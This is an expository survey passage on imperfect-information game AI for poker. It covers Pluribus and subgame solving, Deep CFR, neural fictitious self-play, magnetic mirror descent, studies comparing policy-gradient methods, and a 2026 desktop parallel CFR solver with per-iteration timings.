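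Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player hold'em in 2019, stops its search early without a value network. It prepares a few different strategies for the rest of the hand, and each player chooses among them at the point where the search stops. An opponent can therefore respond to a one-sided strategy even though the program hasn't searched the later rounds in detail.

Poker also makes this kind of search relatively easy because each player has at most 1,326 possible hands and everything else is public. In some games, the set of positions that both players know to be possible is too large to list. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) addresses this problem. Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program, also solves subgames during play.

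### Networks that don't search

Neural networks can also replace the stored strategy. Deep CFR, which Brown and others introduced in 2019, samples the game tree as Monte Carlo CFR does, but estimates the regrets with a network instead of storing them in a table. The network generalizes across similar situations, so no one has to design buckets to group them.

Neural fictitious self-play, from 2016, is a version of fictitious play that trains two neural networks. One learns a best response to the opponent through reinforcement learning, while the other learns to imitate the average of the player's past behavior.

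Policy gradient methods are simpler still. They play the game and make actions that did well more likely, as researchers do when they train programs for single-player tasks. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, plain policy gradients tend to go around in circles. A 2023 method called magnetic mirror descent adds two terms that hold the strategy back. At each decision, Rudolph and colleagues write its update as

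$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The last term limits the size of each step, and the middle one pulls the strategy toward a fixed strategy $\rho$, typically a uniform one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

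$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

Without the pull ($\alpha=0$), the method is Hedge, whose latest strategy can cycle forever. The pull damps the cycles, but the method then approaches the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which players also receive a bonus for randomizing.

Policy gradient methods also use different values from CFR. In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, betting with the 3 earns 1.5 on average once a player holds that card, while its counterfactual value is 0.5 because the player receives the 3 only a third of the time. Policy gradients use the first number, the ordinary value, which a program can estimate by averaging the results of actual hands. Estimating the counterfactual value from single hands requires dividing by the probability of reaching them, which makes the estimates noisy and hard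 for a network to learn. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy gradient method using ordinary values can work in these games. It guarantees that at least one of the strategies the method produces comes close to the modified game's equilibrium.

### Which network method works best?

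Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy gradient methods had a bad reputation because researchers had tuned them badly. The settings that work for hidden-information games encourage random play much more strongly than is usual in single-player tasks. Their study compared magnetic mirror descent and two standard methods, PPO and PPG, with four methods designed for games.

The experiments covered five games, with 50 settings of each method per game and three runs per setting. The five best settings were then each run ten more times with new random seeds, so that a lucky first run couldn't decide the result. Every run lasted 10 million steps. The three policy gradient methods did about equally well and were the strongest overall. Neural fictitious self-play came close in a few cases, as did R-NaD, a more specialized policy gradient method that had reached expert level at Stratego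 without search. ESCHER, the only method based on CFR, was uncompetitive in all five games.

ESCHER is a weak basis for judging neural CFR as a whole. It avoids dividing by small probabilities, but it has to explore by choosing actions uniformly, which makes it hard to visit enough of the important situations in a large game. The study didn't include Deep CFR. It also tested no poker games and no methods that search during play, so its results aren't evidence about programs like DeepStack or ReBeL.

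*BluffJAX* includes both poker and search. In Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, PPO beat random play, but its exploitability fluctuated during training. Combining PPO with neural fictitious self-play improved results in both games but still did not reach an equilibrium in Leduc hold'em. These results seem to conflict with the earlier study, and a weaker push toward random play might explain the difference. Deep CFR came close to an equilibrium in Kuhn poker after 100 iterations but did poorly in Leduc hold'em.

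In heads-up hold'em, two versions of neural fictitious self-play usually lost to ReBeL, although they had trained on 10 million samples and ReBeL on 5 million. Comparing by sample count favors ReBeL, because it solves a subgame to produce its training data and so does much more computation per sample. It also uses the rules of the game to look ahead, which the other methods don't. The result is still evidence that search helps in hold'em.

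### Search on a desktop computer

Libratus used a supercomputer during its match. In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li and Huang (2026) run a similar calculation on a desktop machine, an NVIDIA DGX Spark, using five processor threads and one graphics processor.

The largest test tree has about 1.08 billion states but only 853 public positions. On the flop, one player can hold any of 1,176 hands and the other any of the 1,081 that don't share a card with it, so the total is 853 × 1,176 × 1,081. The program works with lists of hands at each public position, so it never has to visit the states one by one.

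In each iteration, the program first passes each player's probabilities down the tree. The GPU then runs the neural network on all the positions at the edge of the search at once, while the CPU calculates how likely the opponent is to reach each position. The program then passes the values back up the tree and updates the regrets. Most of these calculations don't depend on each other, so different threads can handle different information sets. Parallel processing doesn't change the results.

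| Round | One thread (ms per iteration) | Five threads (ms per iteration) |
|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 8 | 3 |
| Flop | 181 | 54 |
| Turn | 173 | 52 |
| River | 160 | 47 |

At these speeds, the program can run about 100 iterations in five seconds on the largest tree. It can run the hundreds within a few seconds claimed in the paper's abstract only on smaller trees. With 57 public positions, for example, a flop iteration takes about 7 milliseconds, so more than 700 fit in five seconds.

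Li and Huang also compared their program with PokerRL, an open-source solver, on a small river subgame. They turned off the features that PokerRL lacks, and after the same amount of time their program's strategy was about one-seventh as exploitable as PokerRL's. They report no matches, so it isn't clear how much the extra speed would improve play.

### What survives from the competition

These programs still use most of the competition's methods, though often in a different role. Li and Huang's solver uses Discounted CFR, merges hands that differ only in their suits, and considers two or three raise sizes at a time. It evaluates showdowns by sorting the hands, a technique that Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2011 to measure exploitability. Card buckets once determined how a program played, but DeepStack used them to shrink its network's input and Libratus used them to get rough values.

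The use of bet translation has declined the most. DeepStack doesn't need it, and Libratus used it only early in a hand. Libratus also stopped rounding off small probabilities in the last two betting rounds, where the practice had helped Carnegie Mellon's competition entries. None of these poker programs uses EGT or the other early gradient methods, although magnetic mirror descent shares its mathematics with those methods.

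No shared tournament has replaced the competition, so it is hard to say which no-limit program is now the strongest. Slumbot is the nearest thing to a common opponent, and the best published results against it come from programs that search during play, including Supremus and GTO Wizard AI.
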